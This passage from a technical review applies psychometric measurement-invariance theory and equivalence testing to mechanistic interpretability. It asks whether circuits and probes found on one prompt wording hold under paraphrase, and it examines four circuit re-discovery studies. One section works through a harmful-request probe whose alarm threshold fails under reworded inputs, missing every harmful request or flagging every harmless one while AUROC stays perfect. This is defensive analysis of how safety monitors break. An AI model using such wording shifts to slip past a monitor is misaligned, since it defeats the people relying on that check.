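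In psychometrics, strong invariance means equal intercepts. A rank correlation can't establish that, because it stays the same when every score falls by the same amount or shrinks by the same factor. Suppose three circuits score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the original template and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a paraphrase. The rank correlation is 1, so a rule based on rank correlation would treat comparisons between the templates as valid, even though the worst circuit on the original scores higher than the best circuit on the paraphrase.

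The rule is also unreliable with few circuits. If two neighbours among five circuits swap places, Spearman's rank correlation drops to exactly 0.9, so a set of five or fewer passes only if the order is identical. Noise could make a set fail by swapping two circuits of nearly equal quality. A set of three can also pass by chance, because two random orderings of three circuits match one time in six. The example command in F07 names three tasks, so sets this small may be typical.

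The DIF analysis would probably miss a drop that affects every prompt, though it should catch one. If it matches circuits on their total faithfulness, it has the anchor problem, and no prompt stands out when a template lowers every score by 0.3. DIF methods also need hundreds of persons per group, while researchers usually have only a handful of circuits to compare. With so few, the analysis would flag hardly any prompts, even those with large DIF. DIF also concerns how one item works in two groups, but each prompt belongs to only one prompt distribution, so an analyst would have to pair prompts that put the same names and objects into different templates and count each pair as one item.

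Mechanistic Validity's criterion for invariance, called M2, is not the same everywhere in the framework:

- Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* requires comparable results across model sizes and families, and also a test that the metric does not vary significantly between templates.
- Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity*, the formal specification, doesn't mention templates. It requires that scores for matched circuits in one model family differ by no more than the standard deviation across random seeds.
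- Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement-Theoretic Evidence* describes M2 as stability under irrelevant changes such as prompt format and token order.
- Mechanistic Validity's *D — How to Choose an Instrument* assigns M2 only a transfer test between models, and lists new prompt distributions under external validity instead.

A circuit could therefore meet some versions of M2 without anyone having reworded a prompt.

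Applying its own framework, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the IOI circuit's invariance as partial, on the grounds that the circuit is stable between ABBA and BABA prompts. This rating is generous, given that Miller and colleagues and Franco and colleagues found differences between the two name orders.

Mechanistic Validity explains the invariance levels most fully for comparisons between models. It calls a full test "a substantial undertaking" and suggests instead scoring an untrained copy of each model and subtracting that baseline. Subtraction removes differences in intercepts but not in loadings. For example, if q is a circuit's true quality, the score might be 0.1 + 0.8q in one model and 0.3 + 0.4q in another. Subtracting the intercepts leaves 0.8q and 0.4q, so equally good circuits still get different scores. Between two wordings of one task, subtraction would correct even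 less of the difference, unless the untrained model happened to respond to the wordings in the same way as the trained one.

### Testing the mechanism

Even a perfectly invariant metric would not show that a model does a task the same way in every wording. The circuits for two templates could have comparable scores of 0.9 and share no components.

To test the mechanism, we treat task instances as the persons. An instance is the content of a prompt apart from its wording, for example that John gives Mary a bottle at the store. The items are measurements inside the model. They could be the outputs of attention heads, or the readings of probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For instance i, component j and wording g, the factor model becomes

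x_ijg = τ_jg + λ_jg η_i + ε_ijg

where η_i is the task variable. In the simplest case it is 0 or 1, such as whether a certain name has already occurred. Meredith's condition now means that among instances with the same η, knowing the wording does not help to predict the reading.

| Level | What has to hold across wordings | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same components carry the task variable, with the same sign | Different components do the work |
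| Metric | They respond to it equally strongly | The signal is there, but weaker or stronger |
| Scalar | They start from the same baseline | The reading shifts whatever the answer is |
| Strict | Their readings scatter equally around the average | Errors become more or less common, although the averages stay the same |

The level of invariance a researcher needs depends on the claim. Claiming that certain heads do the task requires only configural invariance. Claiming that a head responds to the recipient's name as strongly in a paraphrase as in the original prompt requires metric invariance, and using a fixed threshold on a probe requires scalar invariance.

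The parameters are easier to estimate than in psychometrics, because the researcher wrote the instances and knows η for each. The average reading when η is 0 estimates τ. Subtracting this from the average reading when η is 1 gives an estimate of λ.

Patching experiments mostly give information about λ. The clean and corrupted inputs normally have the same wording, so a component's output changes from τ to τ + λ between them, and the baseline τ cancels. The component's score then depends on λ and on how strongly later components react to it. A circuit search can therefore reveal configural and metric failures but will tend to miss scalar ones. If later components respond non-linearly, however, a shifted baseline can also change the score.

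The cut-off in a circuit search can make a modest metric difference look like a configural failure. With a cut-off of 0.9, an edge whose score falls from 1.0 to 0.8 under a new wording counts as lost, just as it would if its score had fallen to zero.

Whether a configural failure occurs also depends on what counts as a component. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that the algorithms in circuits stay fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes even when the components that implement them change. They suggest using such results to choose the level at which to describe a mechanism. If a different head copies the name when the wording changes, invariance fails for heads but may still hold for the role of copying the name.

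A researcher who defines items by role has to specify the role beforehand, for instance by stating what the head should attend to and what it should write. If "name mover" just means whichever head copies the answer, configural invariance is true by definition whenever the model answers by copying. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid such labels. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and use this to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without describing it. They compare different models, but the idea might also work for one model under two wordings.

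### A probe with an alarm threshold

Suppose a company uses a probe to watch for harmful requests to a model. Here η is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The engineers built the probe with requests in wording A, where harmless requests read 0 and harmful ones read 2, so they set the alarm to go off above 1.0. Users then send requests in three other wordings. Leaving out random scatter for the moment, the readings are:

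| Wording | τ | λ | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Result with the alarm at 1.0 | Level that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | All correct | None |
| B | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | Every harmless request sets off the alarm | Scalar |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | The probe misses every harmful request | Metric |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The probe misses every harmful request | Configural |

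In wordings B and C, the probe still ranks every harmful request above every harmless one. AUROC, a common measure of probe quality, is the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher reading than a random harmless one, so it is 1.0 within each of these wordings. An engineer who looked only at this number would have no reason to suspect that the alarm was useless. Pooling equal numbers of requests from A, B and C gives an AUROC of 0.89, because the harmless requests in B get higher readings than the harmful ones in C.

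The engineers couldn't tell C from D by the alarm alone, because it stays silent in both. They could repair the probe in C by lowering the threshold to 0.4, just as they could repair it in B by raising the threshold to 2.2. No threshold would help in D, because a different component carries the signal, so they would need a new probe that reads from that component. To find out which problem they have, they need examples of both harmful and harmless requests in the new wording, so they can compare the two averages.

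Strict invariance matters once the readings scatter. If two wordings have the same averages but one has more scatter, more harmless requests will exceed the threshold in that wording, as in Meredith's hiring example.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

For templates, *Criterion M2 — Invariance* uses a Welch ANOVA, which compares the averages of several groups without assuming that scores vary equally within each. The metric passes if the p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the true averages were equal, is above 0.05. A high p-value means the data are compatible with equal averages, but they may be just as compatible with a large difference.

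This rule favors small experiments. Koh and Cribbie (2017), in *Robust Tests of Equivalence for k Independent Groups*, point out that a researcher who hopes to find no significant difference is most likely to succeed by using as few cases as possible. Suppose a circuit's average faithfulness is 0.03 lower on a paraphrase than on the original template, scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the researcher considers any difference below 0.05 negligible.

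| Prompts per template | p-value | Result under the ANOVA rule | 90% confidence interval for the difference | Result of an equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | Pass | −0.08 to 0.14 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | Fail | 0.015 to 0.045 | Equivalent |

The small experiment could not rule out a drop of 0.14 and passes. The large one shows that the drop is negligible and fails.

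An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by presuming that there is a difference large enough to matter. In the usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST), the researcher first sets upper and lower bounds on the differences that would be too small to matter. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) calls the point where differences begin to matter the smallest effect size of interest. One test then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference lies above the upper bound, and the other that it lies below the lower bound. If both succeed, the researcher may conclude that the difference is negligible. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds.

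A difference can be statistically significant and still negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, includes 900 matched pairs of puzzles. Four of the 12 models that scored above the floor did significantly better in one language, but by at most 4.8 percentage points. All 12 passed an equivalence test with bounds of 10 points, but some would have failed with bounds of 4 points, so the result depends on the choice of bounds.

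Researchers often choose bounds by convention. *GENIE* (2026), which tests whether measures of novelty survive paraphrasing, uses 0.2 standard deviations of the original scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, also about 0.2 standard deviations, but justifies the choice by noting that human raters typically disagree by more than this. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares two kinds of probe, uses 0.03, twice a tolerance it had already estimated for differences between layers.

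If the mechanism has a practical use, that use is a better basis for the bounds. In the alarm example, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a rise of 0.25 in the baseline would increase false alarms from about 2% to about 7% of harmless requests. If 7% is the most that the company can handle, the bound for an upward shift in τ is 0.25. The bound for λ can be set in the same way, from the largest share of harmful requests that the company can tolerate missing. For a circuit with no application, the choice will be more arbitrary, but stating the bound before seeing the results at least prevents a researcher from choosing one that gives the preferred answer.

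Koh and Cribbie offer a direct replacement for the ANOVA when there are more than two templates. They adapt an equivalence test by Wellek, which looks at

φ² = Σ (group average − overall average)² / variance within groups

for groups of equal size, and concludes that the groups are equivalent if φ² is convincingly below a limit ε². Wellek suggested an ε of about 0.25 for a strict test and 0.50 for a liberal one. For four evenly spaced templates and a standard deviation of 0.2, the strict limit allows the best and worst templates to differ by about 0.07 in faithfulness. In simulations with four groups, Koh and Cribbie's version wrongly declared groups equivalent between 4.2% and 5.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%, even when group sizes and variances were very unequal. Wellek's original version did so more than 10% of the time in some of these conditions.

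Both the ANOVA and this replacement assume that the groups are independent. If the same instances appear in every template, the groups aren't independent, and it is better to compare each instance with itself across templates. A paired test removes the variation between instances, so it can detect or rule out smaller differences with the same number of prompts.

Averages can still hide changes in opposite directions. *Say It Another Way* (2025), an audit of how paraphrasing affects language models, notes that for this reason a non-significant paired test does not show that a model is insensitive to paraphrases. A test for equivalent averages has the same weakness. If rewording raises a component's effect by 0.3 on half the instances and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, a large sample will show that the averages are equivalent. Even Meredith's definition allows this, because it compares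 whole distributions rather than individuals. A researcher who has paired instances can also require that, for example, 95% of them change by less than the bound.

The same problem affects the chi-square tests for the invariance levels. Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017), in *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, note that when a test is not significant, the analyst proceeds as if the constraint were true and carries any error into the next step. In their alternative, the null hypothesis is that the model's misfit exceeds a tolerable size, which the analyst sets using the fit index RMSEA. The software also reports the smallest tolerance at which the model would pass, so readers can judge the result by a stricter or more lenient tolerance than the analyst's.

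### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks down

A language model is a much better subject than a person in one respect, because a researcher can give it the same instance in every wording, while a person can't take a test as a member of two different groups. The distribution of η is then the same in each wording, so if a component's average reading is higher in one wording, it can't be because the instances in that wording had higher values of η. Unlike a person who takes the same test twice, the model also doesn't remember the instance from the previous prompt.

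This eases the anchor problem but doesn't remove it. An instance has the same correct answer in every wording, but the model may represent that answer differently. If GPT-2 small represents Mary as the giver in some paraphrase, a head that normally signals the recipient may be working properly on the wrong input. The low reading could then come from the head or from the earlier steps that supply its input. Restricting the analysis to instances the model answers correctly in both wordings helps, but it may exclude those where the wording matters most.

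*A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) criticizes the standard factor analysis because its results don't explain why invariance fails. Psychologists can't increase someone's ability by one unit and leave everything else alone, but researchers can intervene on a model in almost this way. In the probe example, harmful requests read 0.8 in wording C instead of 2. An engineer could add 1.2 to the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model becomes more likely to refuse. If it does in wording A but not in wording C, the model probably relies on a different direction in C, and the weak reading is only a remnant of the signal.

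However, components affect each other more directly than questions on a test do. The usual factor model assumes that the residuals of different items are uncorrelated, but attention heads in later layers read the outputs of earlier heads, so a deviation in one head spreads to others. Components can also replace each other. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, backup heads took over. Mechanistic Validity describes the typical pattern: removing either of two components does little harm, but removing both does a lot. Hu and colleagues add that the amount of compensation varies from input to input. A head could therefore seem less important in one wording only because its backups compensate more there.

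Knowing η removes part of this difficulty. A psychometrician needs the correlations between items to infer the latent variable, but a researcher who knows its value can estimate τ and λ for each component separately. Recording a component's activation without removing anything also avoids compensation. The correlations still matter for significance tests that count components as independent pieces of evidence. They also matter for claims about what a component contributes to the output, which are safer to test by intervening on the component together with its known backups.

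A further objection is that the factor model is about scores, while a circuit is a set of edges. Psychometrics has no measure like the Jaccard index, and a result such as "these circuits share 43% of their edges" doesn't correspond to any of the levels. But nearly every search method scores each edge before applying a cut-off, and researchers could publish those scores for each wording so that anyone could compare their sizes directly. The comparison has to include how much the scores vary between instances, because they are noisy and Méloux and colleagues regard a component's causal effect as a random variable rather than a fixed property.

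A more serious problem is that the latent variable may not exist. In the factor model, a single quantity influences all the items. A language model might instead find the recipient through several shallow cues, with no component that represents "the recipient". The estimates of λ would still look normal, because each cue correlates with the right answer. Hu and colleagues warn more generally that information can be readable from a network's activations even when the network does not use it.

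Control experiments are the usual protection. *Measurement Validity* requires researchers to repeat a measurement with random directions and on an untrained model. It cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that very flexible methods of matching activations to a variable get almost perfect scores on models with random weights. Psychologists tried a similar control on invariance tests in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works*, where participants answered questions about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense concept. One could do the same with a model by fitting one probe to a real property in one wording and another to randomly shuffled labels in a second wording; a useful invariance test would have to reject this pair.

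Controls of this kind don't help with an artefact that all the wordings share. In every one of Wang and colleagues' IOI templates, in both name orders, the giver's name is the last name before the blank. A model could therefore solve all of them by choosing the name it had not just read, without checking which name occurs twice. Such a mechanism could pass at every level, with any number of prompts, but would fail on a sentence that mentions the recipient last. An invariance result covers only the wordings compared, and it is useful to add wordings that break a regularity in the existing set.

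### Other standards for mechanistic claims

Interpretability researchers have proposed several other standards, most of which address rewording only indirectly. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general. It suggests a measure like the "variance explained" in a regression. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns criteria similar to Wang and colleagues' into formal tests of whether a circuit does what its discoverers claim. The results of any such measure or test can still depend on the prompts used, because a circuit can do well on one template and badly on another.

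Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, much as economists do. They object that papers report a good faithfulness score as if it proved that the circuit causes the behaviour. None of the ten papers they examined closely had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a larger sample of 30, but the coders read only those papers' abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which are weak evidence of what the full texts contain. For patching, Lin and Liu list the assumptions that the circuit is complete, that patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and that the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. They do not list the assumption that a component's effect stays the same when the task is reworded, though any claim about the task in general depends on it.

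Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a stricter procedure with three stages. The researcher first derives a prediction from the mechanism and registers it before generating the test data, then intervenes on the mechanism with proper controls, and finally tests whether the claim holds outside the original conditions without readjusting any settings. The paper tests the procedure on small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, and the registered thresholds eliminated 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. For rewording, the last stage would mean keeping the alarm at 1.0 when moving from wording A to wording B, a test that the probe in the example would fail.

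In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend that patching studies use several prompt distributions and record how much the results vary between them. They don't set a pass mark, and they warn that passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is. They would prefer researchers to develop guidelines gradually on a shared platform that also collects replications and negative results. Such a collection would be especially useful for setting equivalence bounds, because researchers need to know how much component effects normally vary between harmless paraphrases before they can say how much variation is too much.

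## Experiments that search for the circuit again under new wording

The most direct test of whether a circuit depends on wording is to reword the prompts, repeat the search and count the edges that the two circuits share. Four studies have done this. Feldhus et al. and Méloux et al. found much the same circuits after paraphrasing. Wu et al. and Franco et al. searched for a separate circuit for every prompt and found that circuits differ between templates. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies reworded their prompts to different degrees and compared different things.

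### Two reference points for an overlap

Feldhus and colleagues examined models that rate texts on a scale from 1 to 5. In their rewording experiment, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B rated how grammatical a sentence is, how similar two sentences are, and how far one sentence follows from another. They scored edges with a variant of EAP that also tracks information moving between token positions, and kept those with the largest estimated effect on the model's rating.

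They reworded each prompt in two ways. The milder version changes only the instruction, so that "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" becomes "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The stronger version also rephrases the question and renames the fields of the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:".

After the milder rewording, Qwen's 200-edge circuit for the third task had a Jaccard index of 74.9% with the original circuit. This figure is hard to interpret without baselines. If repeating the search with the original wording but different sentences gave an index of 95%, the rewording would have changed the circuit considerably, whereas an index of 70% would mean the rewording had no detectable effect. If two random sets of 200 edges had an index of 70%, the two circuits might share hardly anything beyond chance.

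Feldhus and colleagues measured both a resampling baseline and a random level. For the baseline, they compared circuits from two halves of the data, over ten random splits, and the circuits overlapped by 65 to 70%. For the random level, they drew random sets from the edges that the search had found, which gave an overlap of less than 5%. An overlap of 74.9% is therefore at least as high as changing only the sentences would produce.

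The other cases are less clear. This table gives the overlaps for circuits of 100 edges, where the random level was between 0.5% and 6.8%:

| Model and task | Same wording, two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Fields renamed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammaticality | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
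| Gemma-3-12B, grammaticality | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |
| Average | 64.9% | 61.7% | 42.1% |

Gemma's circuits for grammaticality show why the baseline matters. Circuits from two halves of the data with identical wording overlapped by only 34.9%, so the 34.1% overlap after the stronger rewording is hardly a drop. For Qwen's similarity circuits, the overlap fell from a baseline of 75.2% to 31.6%, so there the rewording clearly had an effect. One could put such cases on a common scale by setting the random level to 0 and the baseline to 1. With a random level of 5%, Qwen's similarity circuits would score 0.78 after the milder rewording and 0.38 after the stronger one.

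Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. The averages support this, but in four of the six cases the overlap was 8 to 18 points below the split-half baseline, or two to three and a half times the standard deviation across the random splits. In the other two it was well above the baseline, which shows that the baseline is not a ceiling. The baseline compares circuits found on two halves of a dataset that share no sentences, whereas the original and reworded prompts contain the same sentences, and the search can use all of them. The baseline therefore overstates the noise in the paraphrase comparison and can obscure a real effect of wording. It would be fairer to use the original wording on one half and the new wording on the other. The noise would then be the same as in the baseline, and any further drop in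 overlap would come from the wording.

The stronger rewording changed the circuits on any reading of the table. Feldhus and colleagues also compared circuits for different rating tasks, and their edges overlapped by 24 to 49%. Five of the six edge overlaps after the stronger rewording were in that range, so renaming a few fields and rephrasing the question can change a circuit's edges roughly as much as asking the model to judge something else. The components changed less, with 51 to 66% still shared. Feldhus and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of the question from that of the field names because the stronger version changes both, although they attribute the drop to the field names.

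### When paraphrasing seems to change less than resampling

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and on two versions of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and "greater-than", where the model must complete a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. They created many datasets under each condition, found a circuit for each dataset, and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits within the condition.

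The average was 0.56 for bootstrap samples, which consist of prompts drawn with replacement from the original dataset. It was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased ones. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is somewhat robust to changes in the prompts, even though individual edges fluctuate.

These averages cover different tasks, because there was no paraphrase condition for subject-verb agreement. Five combinations of model and task have results for all three conditions:

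| Model and task | Bootstrap samples | Fresh datasets | Paraphrased datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Matching the tasks widens the gap between bootstrapping and paraphrasing. A bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between fresh datasets, so the bootstrap and fresh-dataset columns should be about equal if the datasets are the same size, but they differ in every row. The circuits also differ in quality. On IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits found from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for fresh datasets and 16% for paraphrased ones. Resampling the same kind of sentence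 should not have this effect, so the bootstrap datasets probably differed from the others in some other way, such as their size or source.

The fresh datasets are therefore the better baseline. On IOI, paraphrasing and fresh data gave overlaps within 0.02 of each other in all three models, so there is no sign that wording had an effect. On greater-than, paraphrasing gave a lower overlap than fresh data in one model (by 0.10) and a higher one in the other (by 0.34), and it is hard to see how wording alone could explain both.

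Méloux and colleagues do not say how they paraphrased the prompts, so it is unclear how demanding this test was. If each paraphrased dataset mixed several wordings, all the datasets contained similar mixtures and would have led to similar circuits even if the model treated each wording differently. The index also measures agreement only among the paraphrased datasets, not between them and the original.

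The circuits were also very small. With the standard settings, the IOI circuit had 7 edges in each Llama model and 20 in GPT-2 small. Replacing one edge in a 7-edge circuit lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.75. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuit was a single edge, which the search found every time. That score of 1.00 raises the overall bootstrap average from 0.50 to 0.56.

In this study, a change in the search settings had a larger effect than any rewording. On IOI in the instruction-trained Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuit found by summing each edge's scores with the one found by taking their median. The two circuits had 7 and 6 edges and shared 2, a Jaccard index of 0.18, and each disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Anyone who rewords the prompts and adjusts the search at the same time could easily mistake an effect of the settings for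 an effect of the wording.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task passes, and its circuit has a single edge. Passing shows only that a circuit is stable when the same prompts are resampled. If those prompts all came from one template, the test provides no evidence about other templates.

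### A separate circuit for every prompt

Wu and colleagues looked for an effect of wording by comparing the circuits found for individual prompts. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts written in various templates and used their method, CEAP, to score the edges separately for each prompt. For most comparisons, they chose a circuit size at which the average faithfulness error fell below 0.2, then computed the Jaccard index between the circuits for every pair of prompts.

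For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The same two groups appeared when Wu and colleagues ranked all the model's edges by score for each prompt and compared the rankings, so the split is not just a product of the cut-off. They also report differences between templates for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

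Prompts from the same template differ only in the words that fill the slots, so they serve as a resampling baseline. Their circuits were highly similar in most cases. Wu and colleagues also show that CEAP returns circuits at least as stable as those of EAP-IG when they resample the data within a template. The differences between templates remained with CEAP, which makes search noise a less likely explanation.

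Chance overlap depends on the size of the circuits. If two random circuits each contain a share p of the model's edges, their expected Jaccard index is about

p / (2 − p)

Wu and colleagues measure agreement between circuits at sizes including 826 edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so two random circuits of that size would have an agreement of 0.013 on average. For IOI they used 6,000 edges, which raises the agreement expected by chance to 0.10. Even at that size, the circuits missed the faithfulness target.

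Two circuits with "almost no overlap" can still share many more edges than expected by chance. Wu and colleagues report the circuits for two agreement prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". After pruning, the circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they shared 164 edges, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 17.

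These two prompts both ask for a verb that agrees with its subject, so a person might call them one task, but they are different grammatical constructions rather than paraphrases. That difference may greatly affect how a transformer processes them. Wu and colleagues used 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. In six of the frames, the prompt ends with the noun that determines the verb, as in "The teachers the parent", where the next word could be "likes". The information is already at the final position, so the model needs no attention head to fetch it. In the other nine, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", the noun comes earlier, and attention has to carry its number forward. This could explain why there are two groups. If it does, the six frames should fall mostly into one of them. The result would then be about grammatical structure, and would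 not imply that rewording a sentence within one construction also changes the circuit.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse training makes a model use one circuit for all templates. They took models that Leo Gao and colleagues had trained on computer code while forcing most of the weights to zero, along with ordinary dense models for comparison. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it, and the other was to continue correctly after "else" or "elif" in Python. With circuits of about 5% of all edges, the average overlap between different templates was as follows:

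| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, with similar performance (3.7 million nonzero weights) | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Less sparse (14.8 million) | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Most sparse (0.9 million) | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Among the sparse models, the overlap between circuits found under different wordings of the same task rises as the number of nonzero weights falls, but the overlap between circuits for the two tasks rises by a similar amount. A model with fewer weights may have to use the same ones for more purposes. Sparsity did not increase the overlap on either task compared with the dense model of similar performance.

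Franco and colleagues worked with closer paraphrases. They wrote 100 IOI prompts for each of 30 combinations of name order and surface wording, and traced only those that the model answered correctly. Their method, ACC++, starts with the components that directly raise the score of the right answer. For each attention head among them, it finds the signals from earlier components that make the head attend where it does, then repeats this for the components that sent those signals. It needs only one ordinary run of the model. Because it uses no corrupted prompts, there is one less way for a rewording to change what the search targets.

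They grouped the circuits by repeatedly merging the most similar ones. In GPT-2 small, this produced one cluster for each name order, and neither cluster divided clearly by surface wording. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many small clusters that followed surface wording. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, the circuits tended somewhat to separate by name order, but they didn't divide cleanly by name order or surface wording. Because every combination includes 100 prompts with different names and objects, a division by name order means that the order affects the circuit more than those other words do. But clusters can separate cleanly even when they differ only slightly, so the clustering doesn't show how large the effect is.

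The clusters also depend on how finely one describes a circuit. Franco and colleagues compared circuits by their components, by their edges, and by their edges and the channel that each signal uses. A channel is one of the 64 directions along which a head in GPT-2 small can receive information. The clusters matched the templates better as the description became finer. Much of the effect of wording is therefore in the signals between components, which a list of heads would not show.

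The clearest example is head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), the name mover that relies on different cues in the two name orders. Franco and colleagues added up the signals that reach it at the final "to" in a typical circuit for each order and compared the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for signals in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was negative. Head 5.9 received almost identical signals in both orders. Head 3.2 in one order received nearly the same signals as head 4.7 in the other. An edge comparison counts that as a difference, although the two heads may serve the same function.

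For Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues traced one difference between two templates' circuits to a single extra word. One template describes people "working at the" place and the other "commuting to the" place, so the second prompt contains "to" twice. Few people would notice this change or consider it larger than swapping the names. In the second template's circuit, head 4.5 also processes the repeated "to", apparently marking the last one as the place where a name should follow. The two circuits were otherwise very similar.

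In mGPT, a multilingual model, swapping two names changed the circuit more than translating the sentence did. Prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese clustered first by name order and then by language. In Gemma-2 2B, they clustered by language and not by name order. In both models, most components were the same across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

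The models answered all the traced prompts correctly, so the differences between circuits can't reflect differences in success. A model can answer consistently across wordings while using different circuits. However, tracing only correctly answered prompts leaves out the wordings on which the model fails, and those may be the ones a researcher most wants to understand.

### Sources of the disagreement

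The designs of the four studies explain much of the difference in their results:

| Study | One circuit for each | Typical number of edges | Change in wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Dataset | Mostly under 30 | Unspecified paraphrases | Same overlap as with fresh data on IOI |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Dataset with one wording | 50 to 200 | Instruction, then field names too | Small average drop, then a large one |
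| Wu and colleagues | Prompt | Hundreds to thousands | Sentence frames, some with different grammar | Two groups with almost no overlap |
| Franco and colleagues | Prompt | About 150 to 215 | Name order and surface wording | Clusters that depend on the model |

Pooling examples from different templates favours a stable circuit. Suppose a dataset has 15 templates in equal numbers, and the search keeps edges whose average score is above 0.1. It keeps an edge that scores 0.3 in every template but drops one that scores 1 in a single template and 0 in the rest, because that edge averages only 0.07. A pooled circuit therefore consists largely of edges that many templates share, which are the most likely to turn up again under another wording. It can accurately describe what the templates have in common and still leave out most of what the model does on any one of them.

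Feldhus and colleagues used one wording at a time and averaged only over sentences, which separates the effect of wording from that of individual sentences. In their experiment, larger rewordings had larger effects. The same may be true across studies, since Wu and colleagues changed the grammar of the sentence and found the sharpest split. But the effect of an extra "to" on Pythia shows that how large a change seems to a human reader is only a rough guide to how much it affects a model.

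The effect of circuit size is harder to predict. Very small circuits contain only the strongest edges, and some of these recur under almost any condition. When Méloux and colleagues varied all their settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they got 330 circuits. The edge from one of the last MLPs to the output was in 92% of them, and only seven edges were in more than 80%. In a 10-edge circuit, a few such edges would keep the overlap high. But in Feldhus and colleagues' data, larger circuits were more stable. After the stronger rewording, the average overlap was 35% for circuits of 50 edges, 42% for 100 and 48% for 200. Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting the overlap at several sizes, each with its own baseline and random level.

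Search noise affects single prompts the most, because there is no averaging to reduce it. In *Query Circuits*, for example, EAP-IG failed on some prompts but succeeded on their paraphrases. The method in that paper combines scores from several paraphrases, as Franco and colleagues note, which makes it more likely to find a working circuit. But that circuit can't show whether the circuits for individual wordings differ, because the method has already averaged over them.

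Noise of this kind probably does not explain the groups that Wu and colleagues and Franco and colleagues found, because random errors would lower the overlap between all pairs of prompts without sorting them by template. A search could still fail systematically on a particular template, for instance if its gradients approximate the true effects poorly there. But ACC++ and CEAP work in very different ways, and the IOI circuits found with both depend on the template, so the dependence is probably real, at least for small models and at the level of edges.

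These results count against configural invariance when the items are edges or signals, but less so when the items are components, which the models reuse more often. None of the comparisons tests metric invariance directly, because an overlap ignores how strong the shared edges are and a ranking shows only their order. Testing whether two circuits with different edges compute the same thing requires running one circuit on the other's prompts.

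### Defining a task by its circuit

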